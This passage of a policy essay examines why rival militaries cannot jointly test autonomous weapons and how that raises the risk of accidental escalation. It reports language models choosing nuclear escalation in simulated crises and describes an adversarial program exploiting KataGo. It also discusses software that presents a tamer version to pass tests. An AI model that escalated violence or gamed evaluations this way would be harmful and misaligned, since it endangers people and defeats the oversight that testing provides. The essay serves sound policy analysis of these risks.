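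The board said Patriot's automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in which it was used. Like Hawley, it recommended giving operators more control, but operators who stop to check during a heavy attack may let missiles through. The board's summary also mentions a third incident within the coalition, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

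These incidents show only how a clash between opposing swarms might begin. They show how a misreading can lead a system to fire, but the aircraft that Patriot hit had human crews and no software that fired back. The incidents were also not purely interaction failures, because at least one piece of equipment, the Tornado's IFF, did not work as designed.

The cases are more worrying in one respect because the parties were allies who shared identification codes and trained together. The main American identification mode performed very poorly in Iraq, and the board noted that it had already done so in many training exercises. Joint exercises had revealed the weakness, but nobody had fixed it. Testing systems together helps only if somebody acts on the results. Rivals start from a worse position because an adversary's aircraft sends no friendly code and no inquiry could question both crews.

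### A war game about a rival's algorithms

War games place people in an invented crisis and record what they decide. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran two in early 2023 to see how a rival's use of artificial intelligence affects crisis decisions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that earlier warnings of flash wars and inadvertent escalation rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games, so hypotheses about escalation "have not been tested". CSIS also objected that such warnings often leave out the possibility that algorithms reduce tension by giving leaders better information.

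The games had 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival called Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. Both received the same account of the crisis and the military balance, but one group knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities and the other did not. Purple followed a script that became more violent in each of three rounds, whatever Green did.

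In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. No player relied on military options alone, and CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices, although their discussions differed. Players who did not know what Purple's AI could do worried about it, sought more diplomatic contact and wanted both sides to understand each other's capabilities. Some players in the other group feared that Purple's automated warning systems might misread extra reconnaissance flights as preparation for an attack, but thought direct communication could reduce the risk.

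CSIS presented the first-round result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the experiment is too small to support that conclusion strongly. With about 15 players in each group, the study was likely to detect a difference in the share choosing a particular option only if the gap was around 50 percentage points or more. The games also could not have produced a flash war, because no two programs reacted to each other. CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI, while people made all of Green's decisions and Purple followed a script. CSIS acknowledged that the probability of a flash war is not zero. It expected that a human would almost certainly remain in the loop, because senior leaders are unlikely to hand every decision in a crisis to an algorithm. That may be true of presidents, but it may not apply to drones at close range.

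Two other CSIS conclusions matter more for untested weapons. First, gaps in intelligence about an adversary's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once the two states are already fighting below the nuclear level. Second, an attack on a rival's military networks could blind the rival and set off an automated response from a system like the "dead hand," which the Soviet Union developed to launch nuclear weapons.

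### Language models in simulated crises

Simulations with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, put a program on both sides. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises the early work. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. That year, Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. The models' decisions depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne objected that such studies typically used single decisions or simplified payoffs, which leave no room for reputation or learning.

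In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros had language models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. The outcome therefore depended on which models met, much as it did with the booksellers.

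Payne's 2026 study used a simulated nuclear crisis instead of this abstract game. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and neither side saw the other's choice before making its own.

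Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. Actual use of nuclear weapons varied by model:

| Share of a model's games in which it reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The models sometimes reduced the level of violence in these games, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time.

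Time pressure was associated with the largest change in behaviour. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 means full nuclear war. Its win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

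The simulation also included accidents, which bring it closer to the problem of misread signals. With a small probability, the program running the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent action. Only the affected side knew this was an accident; its opponent saw just the action. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars happened this way, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as choices. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program escalated both to full nuclear war. An accident of the same size would have done far less harm if the model had been acting with restraint. Gemini's one full nuclear war was deliberate and came by the fourth turn.

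These percentages describe this particular game more reliably than they describe the models. Accidents could only make matters worse, and every game ended with a winner. No people played under the same rules, so the study cannot show whether human leaders would have been more careful. Each model also played only 14 games' worth, so Claude's record of no full nuclear wars is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

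These games are also far removed from weapons. A model that writes out its reasoning before every turn has little in common with drone software that must respond within a split second. The results are more relevant to decision aids, since defence ministries are already exploring AI for advice in crises, but such advice could start a war only if somebody acted on it.

One finding does apply to systems that have never met under pressure. In games without a deadline, the models generally predicted each other well from past behaviour, but with a deadline that record could mislead them. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and wrote that GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat might mean its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced and predicted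 a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign that same turn. An intelligence service that has watched a rival's automated forces only in quiet periods could make the same mistake.

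## How much can one side learn by testing alone?

A military that cannot test with its rival can test against a stand-in for the rival's system, called a surrogate, built from intelligence, captured equipment or guesswork. From the late 1970s until 1988, for example, the US Air Force secretly flew Soviet-designed MiG fighters over Nevada so that American crews could practise against them. If surrogates work as well for software, Altmann and Sauer's claim that rivals cannot test their programs together matters much less, because each side could look for dangerous interactions on its own.

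An American pilot in a MiG reproduces the real aircraft's speed, turning circle and radar signature, and those properties change slowly. Whether two swarms will start shooting at each other depends on the rival's decision rules, which are harder to observe and can change overnight with a software update.

### Simulation

One side can learn a good deal from simulation even when it doesn't know its rival's rules. In the earlier example of two drone forces, side A deployed ten drones plus 0.8 for every opposing drone it detected, and the numbers settled only if the product of the two sides' multipliers stayed below 1. A's engineers don't know B's multiplier, but they can run their own software against a series of surrogates that react more and more strongly. They will find that the numbers grow without limit once the surrogate's multiplier reaches 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). A's intelligence service then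 only has to judge whether B's multiplier could be as high as 1.25, which is easier than working out its exact value.

A can also widen the margin without B's help. If A lowers its own multiplier to 0.5, the numbers settle as long as B's is below 2. Control engineers use the same reasoning, known as the small-gain theorem, when they connect a device to equipment they do not fully understand. The drawback is that A would be more heavily outnumbered. If B's multiplier is 1.1, A would end up with 33 drones to B's 47, a disadvantage of 1.4 to 1. With its old multiplier, A had 150 to B's 175, or about 1.2 to 1.

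This calculation assumes that A's engineers varied the right thing. If B's software also reacts to jamming or to a sharp turn, tests with surrogates that differ only in how they respond to numbers would never show it. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert warn in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that a low-fidelity simulation can give overly optimistic results. Guertin formerly directed the Pentagon's operational test office. The paper's main example is the Joint Simulation Environment for the F-35 fighter, which can run combat scenarios that would be too expensive or dangerous on an open range. Its developers eventually made it accurate enough for decision-makers to trust, but only with great difficulty.

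DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for the 2024 fiscal year describes how American surrogates for foreign systems fall short. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. The Navy had no simulation of the foreign radars that supply anti-ship missiles with a target location before launch. It tested torpedoes against American countermeasures, which work differently from foreign ones. Adversaries were also developing new threats faster than the Pentagon could model them in detail.

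One of these shortcomings directly limits testing for interaction failures. Most radar emulators on American ranges send out the right signals but do not imitate the processing behind them, so they cannot reproduce how a modern radar adjusts to what it receives. Such an emulator can show whether an American aircraft recognises the radar, but not how the radar and the aircraft's jammer would respond to each other, which is where an interaction failure would arise. DOT&E also expects future radars, radios and jammers to adapt as they learn, in which case even a perfect copy would stop matching the original.

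### Self-play

Self-play requires no intelligence about the adversary, because a program fights copies of itself, often millions of times. It can expose feedback loops that arise when both sides react in the same way, for instance when two copies of a swarm each treat the other's evasive turn as an attack. But it assumes that the adversary's software resembles one's own.

The Amazon booksellers show how much depends on that assumption. If bordeebook's program had been tested against a copy of itself, the price would have risen by about 61% every round (1.270589²), and its owner would have noticed the problem at once. In the same test, profnath's owner would have seen the price drift gently down and concluded that the program was safe, even though both programs contributed to the spiral.

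Self-play can also leave a strong program with serious weaknesses, as happened with the Go program KataGo. KataGo learned the game largely by playing itself and became stronger than the best human players. In research first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by steering KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged, a weakness that KataGo's millions of games against itself had not revealed. The researchers could play against KataGo as often as they liked, whereas a rival military would not have such access to its opponent's system.

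A sensible tester would therefore ask several teams to write surrogates independently. This should help, but the teams would all rely on the same intelligence about the adversary, so their surrogates would probably share some of its errors. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same errors even though they had a correct specification, and teams that have to guess the specification are unlikely to do better.

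### Red teams and captured equipment

A red team is a group of people who play the adversary and try to defeat the system under test. They can invent tricks that no scripted surrogate contains, but they reason from what they know, and the adversary's engineers may know different things. According to DOT&E, American cyber red teams face growing demand and lack expertise in several fields, including the use of AI for attack and defence.

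A red team's instructions matter as much as its skill. A team told to destroy the swarm under test will look for ways to hide from it, blind it or overwhelm it. A team told to look for unwanted escalation would try to make the swarm fire when nobody had attacked. It might also play a nervous adversary who wants to avoid war but will shoot if the swarm comes too close. Any military could give a red team these instructions without its rival's help.

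Captured equipment, such as the drone computer that Ukrainian investigators found in Zaporizhzhia, can remove some of the guesswork about an adversary's systems. If engineers recovered an opposing drone's complete decision software, they could run it against their own in a simulator as often as they liked. That would be the closest one side could come to joint testing without the other's consent.

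One side could learn from the software in a rival's wrecked drone only if the computer survived, its owner had not encrypted it, and the version matched the one in service. Even then, the drone might never have carried the settings its owner reserves for a crisis. Most wreckage also comes from wars, but the knowledge would be most useful before a war starts.

### Live trials

On 9 February 2017, teams from the Georgia Tech Research Institute and the Naval Postgraduate School flew swarms with separately written software against each other at Camp Roberts, a military site in California. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* reports that each team launched ten small foam-winged aircraft, but two had technical faults at launch, so ten faced eight. The aircraft were physically identical but used different decision logic, methods of cooperation and communications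 software. The teams flew three sorties to compare algorithms. Don Davis of Georgia Tech said that, as far as he knew, nobody had flown two autonomous swarms against each other before.

The aircraft had no weapons, so a ground computer decided when one would have been in a position to attack another. A safety pilot stood by for each aircraft, and the autopilots enforced airspace boundaries. Before the flights, the Georgia Tech team tried its tactics in a simulator that ran 30 times faster than real time, then ran the flight software on the actual onboard computers.

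The trial shows that it is technically possible to test opposing swarms together, but it reveals little about accidental escalation. Every aircraft had the others' positions from GPS tracking, which left little room for an error like the misread glint of sunlight in Altmann and Sauer's case. Operators could send high-level commands and a message to engage, so the trial did not test whether the swarms would start a fight on their own. The two institutions had also worked together since 2015. Even if all three sorties had tested escalation and gone well, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

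A more informative version would need only modest changes. Each swarm would have orders to hold fire unless attacked, the organisers would degrade its sensors and feed it false signals, and the ground computer would record which swarm "fired" first and whether the exchange stopped. With ten independently written swarms, a country could test 45 pairs. If 15 pairs escalated after a single false signal, its planners would have good reason to worry about encountering a rival's swarm they had never seen. If none did, the planners could be somewhat reassured, though the ten teams would probably have more in common with each other than with the rival.

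Even a military's own systems can surprise it. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that groups of autonomous systems have weaknesses that tests of a single system may miss. It opens with a hypothetical case in which two attack drones from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, and jamming prevents an operator from deciding which is right. CNAS recommends shared simulation tools and standards for how such systems interact. A government can impose these on its own suppliers but not on an adversary.

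Trials against human pilots have since moved from simulators into the air. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated dogfights in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program received its opponent's exact position, and it often made head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid for human pilots. In September 2023, an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, flew against an F-16 with a human pilot over California, sometimes within 2,000 feet. The X-62A carried safety pilots, who did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA and the US Air Force announced the flights in April 2024 without saying which side had won.

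These experiments tested combat skill, and the second also tested safe flying at close range. Both sides in a dogfight have already committed to fight, so neither experiment could show whether an automated aircraft would start a fight by mistake.

Less is publicly known about Chinese and Russian practice. The Chinese military's newspaper reported in 2021 that fighter pilots were training against AI-controlled opponents in simulators, and that the AI improved by learning from the pilots' tactics. The report is evidence of some kind of surrogate programme, but not of tests for escalation. Outsiders have learned about Russian software partly from wreckage, which can show what a drone was programmed to attack but seldom how its makers tested it. American planners therefore can't assume that the other side has found a dangerous interaction, even if American testers have done everything they can.

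### Combat data

In war, a military encounters its adversary's real systems, including tricks that no red team thought of. According to the Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), much of what the Pentagon learns about a system's performance comes after formal testing has ended. The board recommended continuously testing systems and assessing what adversaries can do. Ukraine has an unusually large body of evidence from combat. By the end of 2024 one system, OCHI, had collected two million hours of drone video, its founder told Reuters.

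Data on this scale can narrow the gap considerably for some purposes. Engineers can measure how Russian jamming affects a guidance system, how often software mistakes a decoy for a vehicle, and how quickly the other side responds to a new tactic. They can build these findings into surrogates and check them against later battles. A surrogate that keeps correctly predicting what the adversary's drones do next deserves more trust than one built from intelligence alone.

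It is much harder to learn from open war how two forces would behave in a peacetime crisis, partly because attacks are common in war. Suppose a sensor reading is 99 times as likely to come from an attacking drone as from a harmless one. At the front, where perhaps half of all approaching drones are attacking, the reading means a 99% chance of an attack. If only one in 10,000 is attacking, as might be true along a tense but peaceful border, the same reading means about a 1% chance. Software that had learned the wartime frequencies would fire in both places.

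Combat records also contain few examples of weapons deciding whether to hold fire, the decision that matters most in a crisis. A drone that shoots unnecessarily at an enemy drone could start a war during a crisis, but in wartime it wastes ammunition, and nobody has much reason to record the shot as a failure. Both armies in Ukraine have set their weapons to fight, so the data contain no evidence of the restraint they might have programmed for peacetime. A good model of Russian drones also might not help against Chinese ones.

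### What American rules require

The US Department of Defense sets out its testing requirements for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Like the 2012 version, the directive requires realistic tests and analysis of emergent behaviour. Testers must do enough to be confident that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and they cannot do this without some surrogate for the adversary. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask an operator.

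After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. A substantial change in the weapon's algorithms, or in the countermeasures it is likely to face, can require a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

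A weapon could meet all these requirements and still take part in a flash war, because the directive does not require testing for escalation. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It is debatable whether that covers a swarm that misreads a glint and fires on an opposing swarm, the kind of target it was built to attack.

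The directive does not require the senior reviews for weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against sudden attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. These weapons still have to pass tests, but they are among the systems most likely to react to an adversary within seconds. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, although a sudden movement by one could set off the other side's swarm.

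These rules may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days (until 3 September) to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid revision, asking how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new version compressed testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending.

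The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the department has disclosed very little about how it applies Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have little means of checking how the rules work in practice.

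### Who does the testing

Under the 2023 directive, the operational test office oversees standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and directs the retesting of changed software. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and to end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work. The armed services carry out most of the tests themselves, so the cut may not reduce the number of tests, but it leaves fewer people outside the services who can question whether a surrogate was realistic.

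The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found similar weaknesses elsewhere in the department. It surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and those from three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps staff apply the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Monitoring is particularly important for untested interactions, because the first sign of one may be a near miss in the field.

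Other new policies aim to field weapons faster. A counter-drone memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 directs the services to reuse each other's test results and allows interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This may avoid pointless work for a known system in a known setting. But an update to the adversary's drones could make an interaction dangerous, and reviewers might not learn of it.

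Automation could make some of this testing faster without weakening it. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that a Pentagon software instruction from the same month connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and release new code. In principle, each update to a swarm could be tested overnight against a library of surrogates, including some that overreact or send false signals, before anyone installed it. Someone would still have to add such surrogates to the library and keep them up to date.

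Control over testing may also move closer to the people who use the weapons. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. That command's testers would understand how units use drones in practice, but they would work for the organisation meant to field them.

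MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that officials setting up the new command say they will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. Such contests can expose weapons that work in theory but not in practice, but they can also select for aggression. If points depend only on how many opposing drones a swarm destroys and how many of its own survive, a swarm that fires at every doubtful signal may beat one that waits to check. The organisers could correct this by including rounds in which the other side never attacks and disqualifying any swarm that fires in one of them.

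## Why do rivals refuse to test together, and how does refusal raise the risk?

Altmann and Sauer assumed that rival militaries would not test their automated weapons together. Some of the best evidence for that assumption comes from a related problem, the inspections that would let states limit their weapons by agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states keep arming at great cost when a deal could leave both sides better off. Each side fears that the other will cheat, and inspections could show that it isn't cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse inspections because information that proves good conduct may also help the adversary to win. They call this the transparency-security trade-off, and they found officials weighing it between the world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq after 1990. The arms races in those three settings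 account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

### What a test gives away

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, which requires a minimum level of openness. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where a base is poorly defended. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more from using that knowledge, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than from keeping the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than this maximum. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, there would be no maximum, and the two states could always find a level of monitoring that worked, however tempting it was to cheat.

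Joint tests would also have a minimum and a maximum number of runs. By the earlier calculation, ruling out a rate of one shooting in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 runs without one. If a rival could learn enough from 500 runs to plan a winning attack, no number of runs would satisfy both governments. If they settled for 500, they could rule out only failure rates above about six in 1,000, which might still be worth knowing.

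The trade-off is probably harsher for joint tests than for inspections. An inspector looking for banned missiles may see a secret radar, but careful planning can sometimes prevent this. When rivals test swarms together, the information needed for safety can itself be the secret. If a rival learns the distance at which a swarm opens fire, it can use that to avoid a clash or to work out how close an attacker can come before the swarm shoots.

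Software that has learned its behaviour may reveal even more. The KataGo study described earlier, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), found that programs far better than any human can still be highly exploitable. Exploitability measures how much more an opponent tailored to one program can win than it could against perfect play. According to *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which covers attacks on systems of several learned programs, these tailored opponents give up general skill to beat one victim. A military with weaker software might therefore beat a stronger rival if it could practise against the rival's program for long enough.

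A joint test would not necessarily give a rival that much practice, since it would produce only a few hundred or a few thousand recorded encounters. The rival could use the recordings to build a better surrogate model of the swarm and train against it, but an attack that exploits an error in the surrogate would fail against the real swarm. Nobody has published a figure for how many encounters a rival would need, so a cautious general has to assume that the number is small.

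### The weaker side's fear of exposure

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them, so no one needed inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a country could quickly call up conscripts or switch its civilian aircraft factories to military production. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them.

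British officials feared that inspections would reveal their country's military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The government worried about France as well as its enemies, because France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and inspections might have shown that Britain could not honour it. The United States similarly feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

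A joint test could expose a side's weakness more dramatically than an inventory of its stockpiles. If one side's swarm lost every simulated encounter, its rival might feel freer to attack, and its allies might doubt that it could protect them. But the weaker side also has a strong interest in preventing an accidental war, which it would probably lose. Which concern matters more to its leaders depends on whether they think a deliberate attack or an accident is more likely.

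Rivals sometimes resist inspections mainly because they fear embarrassment. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to check a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. When negotiations resumed in 1985, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Americans designed narrower inspections, including a sensor at one missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of the others. Once both governments thought they could verify the ban without revealing much that mattered to their security, they were able to conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

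Coe and Vaynman's cases all concern inspections, so they are indirect evidence about joint tests. But they show that governments refuse access over the same concerns that joint testing would raise, and that these governments can reconsider when the terms of access change or when political leaders question what their militaries tell them.

### Tamer versions, updates and the law

Even if two rivals agreed to a test, either could bring software that behaves better than the version it plans to use. It could lengthen the delay before a swarm returns fire to make the swarm look safe, and leave out its best tactics to keep them secret. The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that outsiders can see how an autonomous system behaves but not how it is programmed. Volkswagen exploited a similar gap with diesel car software that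 recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its swarm and its rival's would escalate after a false signal. A joint test with the real software would show whether they would. But if there is a 50% chance that the rival has brought a less aggressive version that always passes, a successful test lowers the government's estimate only to about 18%. A government that fully trusted the result would be worse off than one that had never tested, because it might let its swarm fly closer to the rival's. A rival could also bring a more aggressive version than it intends to deploy, to frighten the other side into keeping its distance.

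The results of a joint test apply only to the software versions tested. The test would give both sides another reason to update, because each would want to replace a program that its rival had studied. The two governments could avoid this problem by changing their tactics but keeping their rules for opening fire fixed, though each would need some assurance that the other was doing the same.

Secrecy and export laws generally forbid officials and companies from giving an adversary classified software or technical data about weapons. Governments can make exceptions, so the laws are a weaker obstacle than the reasons behind them, but they still slow cooperation. Engineers on the two sides can't informally explore whether a limited test would be safe, because even discussing which of their systems' responses to test might reveal something secret. If an exception took a year to approve, both sides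 could have replaced the software it covered by then.

### An illustrative game

A simple game shows how these obstacles can stop a test that would benefit both sides. Each side either brings its real software to a joint test or keeps it back and learns what it can about the other's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better:

| | B reveals | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A reveals | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
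| A withholds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both rivals reveal how their systems behave, they can find and correct dangerous interactions, and neither gains much of an advantage. If neither does, the dangers remain. If only one does, it shows its rival how to win and learns nothing in return.

If B reveals, A gets 3 by revealing and 4 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 by revealing and 1 by withholding. Whatever B does, A does better by withholding. The same is true of B, so each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had revealed. More trust alone won't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because A would gain by withholding even if it were certain that B would reveal.

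Now suppose that withholding while the other side reveals is worth only 2, perhaps because the test reveals too little to help plan an attack. A then does better by revealing if it expects B to reveal, since mutual testing is worth 3, but still does better by withholding if it expects B to withhold. Mutual testing and mutual refusal are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

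If p is the chance that B will reveal, A gets 3p on average by revealing and 2p + (1 − p) by withholding, so revealing is at least as good when p is 50% or more. If A got 2.5 instead of 2 by withholding while B reveals, A would need to be about 67% sure that B will reveal. Assurance measures aim to raise each side's confidence above the threshold, and sealed or neutral tests would aim to lower the threshold by changing the payoffs. For example, if the side that reveals alone got 0.5 instead of 0, with the other original payoffs unchanged, A would need to be only about 33% sure.

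Repeating the tests can help even with the original payoffs. Suppose each side stops revealing for good once the other has withheld. A side that cheats then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time, so revealing is at least as good as cheating if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This favors starting with small tests and adding to them. But the argument assumes that each side can tell when the other has cheated, which would be difficult if the other submitted a tamer version of its system. It also assumes a limit to what cheating can gain, because a state that learned how to win a war might not care about later tests.

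None of this would persuade a government that prefers no testing to honest testing. If revealing its weakness reduced the weaker side's payoff from mutual testing to 0.5, that side would refuse even if it trusted its rival completely, because it gets 1 when nobody tests. The rival would have to offer something else in return, or agree to a test that compares safety without showing which side would win.

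### How refusal adds to the danger

When rivals refuse to test together, dangerous interactions that already exist between their systems stay undiscovered until the forces meet. Rival forces meet regularly in places such as the South China Sea, and Horowitz and Scharre note that drones have been involved in several escalatory incidents there and elsewhere. Human crews can follow a broad order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that no AI system could understand such an order. Language models have since weakened that claim, but a swarm at close quarters still relies on responses fixed in advance. A joint test would let the swarm's designers discover some of the situations they had missed.

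Refusal also encourages each side to plan for the worst. Suppose A's engineers know only that B's swarm takes between one and five seconds to open fire. To be sure of shooting first, they have to set their own delay below one second, which leaves almost no time to check a doubtful signal. If a joint test showed that B's swarm always waits four seconds, A's software could spend three of them checking. But A would also learn that it had four seconds to strike unopposed, which gives B a good reason to keep the delay secret.

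Iraq shows how badly an outsider can misread a refusal. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. In 2002, US intelligence concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that the programmes were continuing. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have accepted them and there would have been no war in 2003. That is difficult to prove, since Washington wanted to remove Saddam anyway, but the misreading is well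 documented. A military that refuses a joint test because its software is poor could likewise appear to be hiding plans to strike first.

Planning for the worst can also feed an arms race. In the master's thesis *Modelling a race for autonomy*, Wilmes (2023) simulated two fictional countries building up autonomous forces. Fewer arms races occurred when both countries reacted less strongly to each other's arming. Limits on autonomy reduced the number of races only slightly, because the countries competed by building more systems instead. Wilmes left trade and active conflict out of the model, but the finding about reactions fits the earlier example of two drone forces.

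#### Less time for testing

Fear of falling behind can weaken even the tests that one side runs alone. Horowitz and Scharre describe a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which countries cut testing short for fear that others will deploy first. Each then fields less reliable weapons, which gives its rivals another reason to hurry. Horowitz and Scharre point out that competitive pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War, and that in the Second World War Germany diverted money to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters that matured only after the war. Commercial rivalry seems to have had a similar effect on the safety of self-driving cars and airliner autopilots.

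In these examples, competition created the pressure, rather than secrecy about testing. Secrecy can make it worse, because a government that can't see how thoroughly its rival tests may assume that the rival barely tests. Suppose two militaries would each prefer to test for 12 months if the other did too. If each believes the other will finish in six months, both may cut their own programmes to match, and neither will learn that the other was willing to test for longer.

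Militaries also have reasons to test thoroughly. They want weapons that work, and in peacetime a few more months of testing may do them little harm. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre themselves thought that talk of an AI arms race was overblown and that armed forces were adopting AI much as they had adopted computers. But the Pentagon has since made cuts to its test office and sped up approvals, which fits their warning better.

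#### Accident or attack

If an autonomous weapon fires during a crisis, the other side has to decide whether its rival's leaders meant it to. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that it is hard to signal that a software event was an accident. If those leaders have lost contact with the weapon, they may not know whether it fired by accident either, and they may be unable to call it back.

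Joint tests could make it easier to believe that a shot was an accident. Suppose that on a tense day a government sees a 1% chance that its rival will begin a deliberate attack with a single shot, and then a shot hits one of its ships. If joint tests had shown that one in 100 encounters between the two sides' systems leads to an accidental shot, an accident would be about as likely as an attack, and the government would have a strong reason to wait. A government that had never seen the two systems together might assume an accident rate of one in 1,000 and put the chance of an attack at about 91%.

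Ignorance can also lead to the opposite mistake, since a government that overestimates the accident rate might mistake a real attack for an accident and wait to respond. But if both sides know about a fault, a dishonest government could attack, blame the software and gain several hours while its rival checked the test records.

### When secrecy might keep the peace

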